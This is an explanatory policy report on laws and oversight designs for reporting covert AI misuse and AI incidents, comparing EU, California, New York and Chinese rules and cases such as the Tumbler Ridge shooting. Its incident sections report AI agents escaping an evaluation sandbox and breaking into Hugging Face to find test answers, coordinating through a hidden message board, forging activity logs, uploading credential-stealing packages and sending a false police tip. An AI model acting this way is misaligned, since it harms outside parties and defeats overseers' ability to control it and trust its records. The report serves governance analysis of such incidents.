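# Duties to report and investigate covert misuse of AI models and compute

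## What is covert misuse of AI, and who could notice it?

Covert misuse of AI is harmful or forbidden use of an AI model, or of the computing power behind it, that the user conceals from those who could stop it. For example, someone might use a series of false accounts to ask a chatbot for help with a weapon, or run a stolen copy of a model on rented machines. Lawmakers who want to uncover such misuse can broadly either require the many firms and people who build, supply and use AI to report what they suspect, or give a central body the power to investigate. Which works better depends a good deal on what the user is hiding and who is in a position to notice it.

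### Models, weights and compute

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, computers process an enormous quantity of text and other data, and gradually adjust the weights until the model's outputs become useful. Training is a single large project, after which the model can be run every time someone types a question. Running it to get an answer is called inference. Both training and inference need compute, meaning specialised chips and the processing they do. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models, and laws often define it by the amount of computation used to train it.

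Much of the problem is that model weights can be copied. Anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model, and the developer may never know. Compute is easier to control. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes frontier models as the product of data centres that house tens of thousands of chips, and argues that governments can regulate hardware more easily than the other ingredients of AI because they can detect it, count it and deny people access to it. These data centres cost so much to build that many developers rent compute from a cloud company, which might notice misuse. But some of the largest AI firms run their own data centres, and in those cases the developer and the compute provider are the same company.

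### What the user conceals

Even when a developer handles every request to a public model on its own systems, a user can conceal their identity or purpose. For example, they might open many accounts under false names and split a project across them so that each conversation looks like homework. The developer then has all the evidence but may fail to connect it.

When a user runs a private copy of a model's weights, the developer has no record of their conversations. The user may have broken in and stolen the weights, or an employee may have passed them on. If the model is open-weight, anyone may download the weights, so no theft is needed. Others can then notice only the compute the copy runs on, so a careful thief also has to disguise the machines or the reason for renting them.

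Sometimes a firm hides the compute itself. To train a model without telling the authority, it could buy chips through an intermediary and install them at an undeclared site, rent computing power in a shell company's name, or split the job among several cloud companies so that none of them sees its full size.

Insiders can misuse a model without faking accounts or invoices. An engineer with a valid login can put it to forbidden use on the firm's own machines, or an executive can order someone to do so. They have to hide only the misuse itself, and colleagues are best placed to notice it.

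Many current reporting laws also cover AI agents (systems that carry out tasks such as running programs or sending messages with little supervision) that act without authorisation. This is a different problem from covert misuse, since there may be no human wrongdoer and nobody hiding anything, but the two can look alike from outside for some time. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a proposal for how developers should respond to incidents, describes an imaginary case in which a worldwide network of agents hunts for trade secrets about American computer chips, using cyberattacks and deceptive messages aimed at particular people, and nobody can tell who has been prompting them. A witness would have to decide whether to report before knowing which of the two problems it was. This is a fair practical reason for putting both under the same reporting rules, even though the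 remedies differ.

### What each participant can see

The developer can see the most if the model runs on its own systems and customers reach it only through an interface. O'Brien and colleagues listed ways such a developer can respond to a problem: block particular users, limit how many requests they make, filter the outputs, forbid certain uses, or withdraw the model. Detecting the problem is harder, and they expected developers to struggle with the volume of data, the trade-off between false alarms and missed cases, and skilled adversaries who know how to avoid standard monitoring. They excluded open-weight models because a developer largely cannot enforce restrictions on a model that other people are running.

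In another part of their imaginary case, a company loosens a limit on how many requests customers may send each hour, and opposition forces in a small country use the model to run a campaign to destabilise the government. Investigative journalists uncover the campaign. The company's security team restores the limit and informs customers and government agencies only after learning of the campaign from the press, and identifying the culprits takes several more months. The case is invented, so it isn't evidence of how often developers miss misuse, but its writers, who want developers to monitor their models closely, still imagined outsiders noticing first.

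A cloud company sees much less of the content but more of how customers use the hardware. According to Heim and colleagues, it has at least billing information and basic technical data on each customer's hardware use. From these it could probably tell whether a large job is training or inference and calculate how much compute it used, although the paper lists making these methods hard to evade as an unsolved problem. Without access to the customer's code and data, the company could not tell what data went into the training or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

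Scale also limits what a cloud company can notice. Heim and colleagues meant to cover only customers whose workloads are big enough for frontier AI, not small firms or individuals. One person asking a public chatbot for a dangerous recipe uses very little compute, and the cloud company can't distinguish that request from the developer's ordinary business. A cloud company may therefore be well placed to notice a secret training run, but it is unlikely to notice most misuse by single users.

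Other participants hold smaller pieces:

| Participant | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer running its own model | Conversations, accounts, payments, patterns across accounts | The real person behind an account; what happens after the answer; use of a copy held elsewhere |
| Cloud provider | Customer and billing details, chip use, volume of network traffic | The content of the work; jobs the same customer runs with other providers |
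| Chip seller | Orders, buyers, shipments, delivery addresses | Later resale; what the chips compute |
| Data-centre operator who lets space to the owner of the machines | Power draw, cooling, network connections, people and equipment going in and out | What the machines compute; who the tenant's own customers are |
| Employee | Internal orders, projects, some access records, colleagues' conduct | Work in other teams; what managers keep to a small circle |
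| Business customer who builds a product on the model | Its own users' accounts and, often, their conversations | The same users' activity on other services |
| Individual user | The model's answers; what friends or associates say they are doing with it | Nearly everything else |

Only the first two rows are based on the detailed work just described. The others are inferences from what each party normally handles, and some contracts will let these parties see more or less than the table shows.

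No single participant sees a whole case of covert misuse. If a thief runs stolen weights on a private cluster, the developer sees nothing after the theft, the chip seller has an invoice with a plausible company name, and the data-centre operator has a large electricity bill that looks like any other tenant's. None of these facts is suspicious by itself. Someone would have to combine them to notice the misuse, and none of the three has much reason to.

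Noticing possible misuse also doesn't always lead to reporting it to the authorities. Heim and colleagues thought that in many cases cloud companies should keep their records private and hand them over only when existing law requires it, for instance under a warrant. For something like a very large training run, they thought regulators might require companies to report without being asked. They also observed that governments rely on developers' voluntary disclosures for much of what they know about frontier AI, and that developers have growing incentives to obscure this information. O'Brien and colleagues found that developers have similar reasons not to act on problems in their own models, including reputational damage, lost income, legal exposure and the fear that a less careful competitor will get ahead.

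### Police patrols and fire alarms

A general reporting duty legally requires many kinds of participant to report suspected misuse. In central inspection, a public body, or auditors it licenses, checks compliance and has rights of access to documents, systems or premises. Inspectors choose their targets and look for problems themselves, whereas an authority that relies on reports has to wait for someone else to notice something.

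Political scientists have argued about this choice since long before frontier AI. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, described two ways the United States Congress oversees government agencies. In "police patrols", according to their definition quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), Congress on its own initiative "examines a sample of executive-agency activities" to detect and remedy violations and to discourage them through surveillance. The manual's example is the yearly hearing at which committee members question agency heads about their budgets. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agency decisions, accuse agencies of violating Congress's goals, and seek a remedy from the agencies, the courts or Congress itself.

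McCubbins and Schwartz thought legislators had good reason to prefer alarms. Patrolling takes up a legislator's time and effort, and it covers only a sample, so it misses violations elsewhere. With an alarm system, people who already care about the outcome do the watching, and the legislator steps in when one of them complains. The Congressional Research Service adds that outsiders and experts can monitor more activities, in greater depth, than Congress could by itself, and that Congress can then start from a known problem that somebody has already analysed. So a legislature that seldom patrols has not necessarily given up on oversight.

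The manual gives an example of an alarm from 2014, when CNN, other news outlets and an inspector general reported that veterans had died while on long waiting lists for care at government health facilities. Congress investigated and passed legislation. Inspectors general are officials with a mandate to audit and investigate, so part of this alarm came from somebody on patrol, and the two methods are less separate in practice than their names suggest.

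The argument is weaker for covert misuse of AI. McCubbins and Schwartz's alarms depend on people with a grievance. A veteran who cannot get an appointment knows about the problem and has good reason to complain. If someone is quietly preparing an attack with a model's help, there may be no victim until the attack takes place. Before that, the people closest to the evidence are billing staff, a chip distributor or perhaps a colleague. They have suffered no harm, and they could lose a customer or a job by reporting what they see. A legal duty would have to oblige them to speak, since they would otherwise have little motive to.

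Patrols, on the other hand, can help even when they find nothing, because a firm that expects an inspector may behave better. How much this helps against covert misuse depends on whether the wrongdoer is on the inspector's list.

### When an alarm can be believed

Alarms can also be false. Lupia and McCubbins (1994) complained in *Learning from Oversight* that earlier scholars had assumed either that agencies would mislead legislators or that oversight would prevent it. They set out to derive the conditions under which legislators can cope with agencies that know more than they do. Their companion article of the same year, *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, models the problem simply enough to follow step by step.

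An agency proposes a new policy, *o*, to replace the existing one, *sq*. Policies are points on a line, and the legislator wants whichever is closer to her ideal point, but she may not know where *o* is. An informed party, called the fire alarm, does know. It tells her either that *o* is better for her than *sq* or that it isn't, but it may lie because it has its own preferences. With probability *v*, a third party (the verifier) then reveals the truth, and if the fire alarm lied, it incurs a penalty *t*. The expected penalty for a lie is therefore *t* × *v*. The legislator can still spend resources to investigate for herself before she accepts or rejects the proposal.

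If the penalty for lying is 10 and the chance of exposure is one in ten, the expected penalty is 1, so the alarm will lie only when it would gain more than 1. A legislator who hears "better" cannot be sure that it is true, but she can rule out the cases in which *o* is only slightly worse than *sq*, because the alarm would gain too little from lying in those cases. She learns only a little this way, but she learns more as the expected penalty, *t* × *v*, grows. The penalty does not have to be large or certain, as long as there is some chance of catching a liar and some chance of punishing one who is caught.

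Lupia and McCubbins identified four conditions that can let the legislator learn from an informed person who raises an alarm: the person faces a penalty for lying, makes a sacrifice she can observe, probably wants the same outcome as she does, or sends a message that somebody is likely to verify. Except in a few extreme cases, no single condition is necessary or sufficient, but she learns nothing from alarms if all four are absent. If investigating for herself would also take too many resources, she effectively gives up her power when she delegates it to the agency.

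They wrote about Congress, but their conditions are also a reasonable test for reports about AI. Suppose someone anonymously reports that a rival firm is secretly training a forbidden model. The sender faces no penalty if the report is false, has spent nothing on it, and gains if the rival gets into trouble, so the report's credibility depends almost entirely on whether somebody can check it. A cloud company that reports one of its own large customers is more credible because it risks losing income.

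Two features of the model fit covert misuse badly. First, the alarm always reports, and chooses only whether to tell the truth or lie. With AI, the likelier failure is silence, and a penalty for false reports does nothing to prevent silence and might well encourage it. Second, the legislator in the basic version always discovers the truth if she pays to investigate, though Lupia and McCubbins note that their reasoning extends easily to investigations that sometimes fail. Investigations will sometimes fail when the other side is hiding things, and an inspector who finds a declared data centre in good order has learned nothing about an undeclared one. But an inspector can also act as the verifier. In the model, an authority able to check the reports it receives would raise *v*, and so receive more truthful reports in the first place.

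## Which AI incidents must developers report today?

Current AI reporting laws apply almost only to developers, although others might also notice covert misuse. They cover incidents that have already happened, such as a death or a model breaking into another company's computers. A developer that only suspects a customer of planning misuse usually has no duty under these laws to tell anyone.

### The European Union

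Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. This category is the Act's nearest equivalent to frontier models. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, the Act's safety rules apply to any company that used at least 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the AI Office grants a waiver.

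Everything then depends on what counts as serious. Under the Act, an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis by the Institute for Law and AI, explains why this definition suits frontier models badly. The Act distinguishes a model, which is essentially a set of weights, from a system, which is a model set up for a particular use. Legislators first wrote the Act for systems. They added a section on models after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, but kept the old definition of a serious incident. For systems, "property" seems to mean physical objects. If an AI model breaks into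 a company's database without hurting anyone or physically damaging anything, the incident may not count as serious under the Act.

The Commission has tried to close this gap by interpretation. Paragraph 103 of its guidelines extends the term to "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure". Its examples are cyberattacks and the exfiltration of a model's weights, meaning that somebody, or the model itself, copies them out of a secure environment. The Code of Practice is a set of commitments that developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Under Measure 9.3, which has similar wording, signatories must report if their model's involvement directly or indirectly led to a serious cybersecurity breach.

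Neither document binds a court, and the Code is voluntary. But only the Commission enforces these rules, and it has announced that it will do so according to its own interpretation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code. Meta declined, so it has to show compliance in some other way.

The Code also sets deadlines by type of harm, which Kodama and Chen list. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must include the chain of events and a root cause analysis. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its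 worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California and New York

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", who have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. They have 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that handles disasters. There are four categories:

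- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises, which means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

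The first three categories apply only after somebody has suffered serious harm. A developer that discovers a foreign state has copied its model's weights may therefore have no duty to tell California if nobody has yet been harmed. The EU Code would require the developer to report the same theft within five days. This difference matters for covert misuse because a warning would be most useful between the theft and the first injury. The fourth category doesn't require harm, but LawAI argues that developers can't confidently judge whether an incident demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer that would rather not report an incident can easily decide that it doesn't meet this standard.

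SB 53 also has a faster deadline of 24 hours. In the statutory text that Kodama and Chen reproduce, it applies when a developer discovers that "a critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so the event must first fit one of the four categories. A conversation in which a user plans a poisoning does not fit any of them if nobody has been poisoned yet, so the 24-hour deadline does not apply.

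According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators narrowed the law through amendments. These limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The duty to report applies to all frontier developers, but the penalty clause applies only to "large" ones, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The state learns fairly little even when a developer reports an incident. The report needs to include only the incident's date, the reason it qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a short description. LawAI points out that SB 53 does not authorise the Office of Emergency Services to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up. The office can share reports with the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but not with other developers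 who might have the same weakness. The public sees only an annual summary, because the California Legislature exempted the reports themselves from the state's public-records law.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same 10²⁶ threshold, and Kodama and Chen describe it as quite similar to SB 53 apart from its shorter deadline and more detailed requirements for developers' safety frameworks. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), a company must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning facts that make it reasonable to believe so. The second condition means a company can't postpone the deadline by taking a long time to reach a conclusion. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must also notify the police or another suitable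 authority within 24 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. It opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and the state's Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit a week later, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a National Law Review guide for companies. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027.

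### China's rule on users

China requires companies that offer generative AI services to the public to report users' illegal activities. The duty comes from Article 14 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. A provider that discovers a user is using its service for illegal activities must act against the user, for instance by issuing a warning or suspending the service, keep the relevant records, and report to the competent authorities. This applies even if nobody has been harmed. Because Chinese law also forbids a good deal of political speech, the duty covers far more than weapons and cyberattacks.

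| Regime | Who must report | What triggers the duty | To whom, and how fast | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident, which the Commission reads to include serious cybersecurity breaches | AI Office; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
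| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | One of four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require serious harm | Office of Emergency Services; 15 days. A suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses imminent danger to life | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident, or facts that make it reasonable to believe in one | Department of Financial Services; 72 hours. A suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses imminent danger to life | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
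| China, Interim Measures, Article 14 | Providers of generative AI services to the public | Discovery that a user is engaged in illegal activities | Competent authorities; no fixed number of days | Set by other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law |

### The Hugging Face breach

The best-known test of these rules came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI ran an internal evaluation of how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that, by OpenAI's account, the company had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. It kept the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only internet connection was an internal service that fetched software packages.

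The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's network until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, might be storing the answers to the test. They broke into its systems using stolen credentials and other methods. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its evaluation.

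Outside investigators later found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a message board where they could leave each other notes, and that 700 of them joined the attack, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, but LawAI shows that the company could have argued that it had no duty to. The breach probably wasn't a serious incident under the Act's own definition, because Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, nothing physical was damaged, and there was no sign of a sufficiently serious violation of fundamental rights. The argument for reporting rests on the Commission's wider reading. The guidelines' examples of a breach "related to the model" include a model that copies out its own weights, so the model can evidently be the attacker as well as the target. The Code also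 lists cyber offence as one of the risks that signatories must address. This breach seems serious, given the number of agents involved, the forged records, and the fact that the agents defeated the measures meant to isolate them from one another.

The Act applies to models that a company has placed on the EU market, and it is uncertain whether it also covers purely internal models. The model mainly responsible for the incident was an internal one that OpenAI said it did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and OpenAI released that model to the public on 9 July, after the incident began but before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. LawAI thinks Sol's involvement brought the incident under the Act, and the report would then have had to cover the internal model too. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument for not reporting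 the incident.

OpenAI's decision to report doesn't settle any of this, since a company may report an incident without believing that it must.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, which left only the fourth category, deception. KQED reported that the state's law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. In Kodama and Chen's account, the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. On that reading, the forged logs arguably fell within the fourth category. That argument would fail if the deception didn't demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk,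 or if OpenAI had trained the internal model with less than 10²⁶ operations. Public information does not settle how much compute OpenAI used to train it.

### The RubyGems incident

In May 2026, OpenAI agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, the registry where programmers download Ruby packages. Some of them tried to steal users' credentials. According to LawAI, OpenAI did not report this incident to the AI Office. OpenAI has not said whether it reported another incident, a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

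RubyGems is a harder case than Hugging Face under EU law. Anyone may upload a package to a public registry, so the mass uploads were not obviously a break-in, and an attempt to steal credentials isn't clearly a breach unless it succeeds. If the incident involved only unreleased models, a narrow reading of the Act would exclude it.

On the other hand, software that tries to steal passwords from strangers is the kind of cyber offence that the Code tells developers to guard against, and Measure 9.3 covers indirect involvement. A report in May would have helped the AI Office understand the risks of these agents well before the attack on Hugging Face. LawAI suggests that uncertainty about the scope of the duty may partly explain OpenAI's silence, though it doesn't accuse the company of breaking the law. LawAI also worries that developers will generally choose the narrower reading when they have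 the choice.

SB 53 almost certainly did not require a report either, because the incident involved no death, injury or damage on the scale the law specifies. Both incidents took place before August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on frontier models, so they are better evidence of how a developer interprets an unclear duty than of how it behaves under threat of a fine.

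### Incidents that the developer doesn't notice

A reporting duty that begins with discovery does not cover incidents that the developer never discovers. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case from July 2026, when an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before detection, so a 72-hour deadline would have done little to shorten it, even if the incident had been reportable.

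*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, observes that the public learned of recent incidents through independent researchers, companies that agents had broken into, government evaluators and announcements by AI firms, rather than through mandatory reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Outsiders cannot tell whether an absence of reports means that no incidents met the threshold, that developers failed to notice them, or that developers noticed them and did not report them.

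### Proposed repairs

LawAI has proposed a set of amendments to SB 53. The most important would make a developer report certain events as soon as they occur, whether or not they cause harm:

- unauthorised access to unreleased model weights, or changing or copying them out
- a model getting around its developer's controls
- a cyberattack that a model carries out autonomously
- damage to critical infrastructure, or disruption of it

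An engineer can observe all of these, so the developer wouldn't have to judge how much catastrophic risk had increased. The theft of weights by a foreign state and the Hugging Face breach would plainly qualify, and the RubyGems incident probably would too if the uploads count as an autonomous cyberattack.

Another amendment would require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Without it, a wider definition might discourage companies from looking for incidents, because they would have to report more of what they found. LawAI would also make the duty depend on the developer instead of the particular model. As training methods become more efficient, models trained with less than 10²⁶ operations will probably outperform today's best, and a threshold based on the model would miss them.

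The proposal also covers near misses and any other event that the developer itself considers important for public safety, public health or national security. LawAI argues that this last provision creates little legal uncertainty, because it depends on what the developer actually believes. But it would be hard to enforce, because the state would have to prove that a company thought an event was important and didn't report it. The provision would probably help most with companies that already want to report and need a legal reason to.

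The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 18 September, addresses part of this problem. It requires state agencies to recommend amendments by 16 November, including an updated definition of a critical safety incident to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", but doesn't itself change the definition. The preamble cites apparent attempts by individuals to use AI to create bioweapons as a reason for new rules. However, the paragraph on incident reporting refers only to loss of control, so the order doesn't seek a wider duty to report misuse by people.

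The recommendations, released on 18 November, include more reporting of safety incidents, according to the Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the reporting deadline would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. Legislators could not propose new bills until they returned to Sacramento on 7 December, and the original four categories remain the law until they pass one.

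The European Commission could do much without new legislation. LawAI wants the AI Office to amend its guidelines to confirm that serious incidents include attacks by a model, and to clarify when near misses count. LawAI also suggests requiring developers to report incidents involving internal models whenever there is a substantial impact within the EU, but admits that the Act may not support such a broad reading.

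The United States has no general federal duty to report dangerous AI behaviour, as the broadcaster CNA explained in September 2026. Some older laws may happen to cover an AI incident. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and every state has a law on breaches of personal data. But a company that discovers alarming behaviour during testing may have no duty to disclose it if no investors, consumers or personal data are affected.

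Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026 to fill this gap. It would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Department of Commerce, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The department would then have 48 hours to pass the most serious incidents on to congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs. Including dangerous capabilities would be a change, because developers would have to report what a model can do before anyone has used it that way. The department would decide which models the bill covers and set the reporting thresholds, so the bill's reach is unknown. The bill is not law. Tam's *United States*, a survey of the emerging rules for businesses, notes that several proposals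 in Congress include incident reporting and that none has passed.

Meanwhile the federal government has relied on asking developers to report incidents. In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and began designing a process for this. Three federal agencies published voluntary guidance the same month. According to Hoefer, the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. It also defines near misses and sets up channels for sharing them. The definition of a control incident is close to the observable trigger that LawAI wants, but developers don't have to follow the guidance.

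### How far this is from a general reporting duty

The federal definition of a control incident also leaves out most covert misuse. If an adversary directs the model's actions, for example by hiding instructions in a document the model reads, the guidance does not treat the result primarily as a control incident. The White House process is meant to be broader and to cover hacks and jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its restrictions. But the events of 2026 have mostly pushed lawmakers towards rules for models that misbehave without being asked, and many of the proposed fixes would do little about people who deliberately misuse a model.

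In the earlier example, a person uses false accounts to ask a chatbot for help with a weapon. If the developer connects the accounts and becomes fairly sure of what is going on, it has no duty to report in California until the plan contributes to a catastrophe. The same is probably true under New York's similar law. In the EU, the developer would have to report if the model's help directly or indirectly led to a single death, but not on a strong suspicion alone. Only the Chinese rule clearly applies before anyone is hurt, and then only if the provider discovers illegal activity. Elsewhere, whether to tell the police is largely up to the company.

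Almost nobody except the developer has to report AI incidents. California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, and New York will accept reports from the public too, but neither state requires the public to report. Signatories of the EU Code must tell downstream businesses and users which reporting channels exist, but those businesses and users don't have to use them. Buying an ordinary AI application does not make a business subject to the RAISE Act's duties for developers.

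Anthropic has privately shared with members of Congress a draft federal bill that would require registered outside evaluators to report certain imminent risks to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts. Developers would still have their own duty to report, and would find it harder to keep an incident quiet if an evaluator knew about it. The draft would also override some state laws on incident reporting, so the total number of duties might not increase.

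Even a much better law for frontier developers would miss models that run on computers those developers don't control. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue for independent reporting that also covers open models and AI agents. They cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers showing that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to the next, and adapt its strategy as it spread. The owners of the infected computers or the companies that host them would probably notice such a worm first, but the AI incident laws in California, New York and the EU do not require any of them to report it.

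## Should an AI company report a suspicious user to the authorities?

In Canada and the United States, an AI company that suspects a user of planning violence may tell the police, but no general law requires it to. OpenAI faced this choice in 2025 over a user who killed eight people the following year. That case has since prompted much of the debate about whether reporting should stay voluntary.

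### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had described scenarios involving gun violence. Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the police, according to a letter to Canada's AI minister from Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer her, because it found no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

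Employees apparently disagreed about this. Van Dort writes in *Closing the Reporting Gap*, an article for a Minnesota law journal, that about a dozen of them reviewed the posts. Some saw signs of real-world violence and urged the company to alert Canadian police, according to Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*.

On 10 February 2026 the user shot dead two relatives at home and six people at the local secondary school, then killed herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal police force, only after the shooting. Once her name was public, the company found that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

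Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting on 24 February and left disappointed by the lack of "concrete changes", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. Two days later, O'Leary wrote in a letter that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, because a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. She added that mental health and behavioural experts now helped assess difficult cases, and that OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025 to police under the new protocol.

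This is easy to say after a shooting, and outsiders can't check it without seeing the messages. The date the criteria changed is also unclear. O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months ago", and Global News reported that OpenAI didn't answer when asked for the exact date. If the change came before the shooting, OpenAI could have used the new criteria to recheck accounts it had already banned. Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reports that the AI minister asked in March for such a review of every message the company had flagged in the past year.

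Survivors and witnesses have sued OpenAI in the United States. On 21 September, British Columbia and the local school district also sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in San Francisco. Their central allegation, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*, is that reviewers concluded that the user posed a credible risk and recommended a referral, but the company's leadership declined. The claims include negligence, aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and liability for a defective product. The plaintiffs assert that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*.

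OpenAI acknowledges that it flagged, reviewed and banned the user's account but decided not to refer the case to the police. Altman has apologised for not alerting them. But no court had tested the claims against the company by early September, when The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reported on the litigation, and the province was still asking for the chat logs when it sued. The allegation that leadership overruled its reviewers remains unproven, and nobody can be sure what the police would have done if OpenAI had called them eight months before the attack.

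### Accounts banned over biological weapons

In July 2026 a Wall Street Journal investigation found that OpenAI had also banned accounts whose users sought information about biological weapons and poisons, without telling the police. The finding is based on unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to IBTimes UK's summary of the investigation, *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. OpenAI replied that it reports conversations when it identifies an imminent and credible risk of harm.

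A test that requires an imminent threat works poorly for biological weapons. Someone with a gun at home could attack the same day, but someone trying to make a pathogen may need months to acquire the skills and materials. Their early questions will almost never be evidence of an imminent attack, even if the person is serious about carrying one out. By the time an attack is imminent, the user may have stopped asking the chatbot questions.

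However, students, vaccine researchers and novelists ask about the same pathogens, and the reporting doesn't establish that any of the banned users intended to hurt anyone. AI firms also argue that a flexible response lets them deal with threats without disrupting legitimate research. A threshold that doesn't require imminent harm would need other signs to separate curiosity from preparation, such as repeated attempts to get around refusals or questions about buying restricted materials.

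### The therapist's duty to warn

The best-known legal argument for a duty to report is based on a murder in California, which Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, recounts. In 1969, a psychiatric patient named Prosenjit Poddar told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist notified the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her.

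Her family sued. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a mental health professional who has good reason to believe a client poses a serious danger to an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person, such as warning them or notifying the police. Most American states now recognise some version of this rule.

Lior finds the extension to AI companies appealing. Like a therapist, a company may have special knowledge of a threat and be able to pass it on. A company should also find it easier to justify breaking confidence, because AI companies in the United States have much weaker duties of confidentiality than the strict ones therapists have.

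An opponent can answer that the analogy leaves out the reason for the therapist's duty. American tort law doesn't normally oblige anyone to protect a stranger from someone else's crime. The California court made an exception because a therapist and a patient have a "special relationship". The therapist examines and treats the patient, and uses professional training to judge how dangerous he is. A company that sells access to a chatbot does none of this for its hundreds of millions of users.

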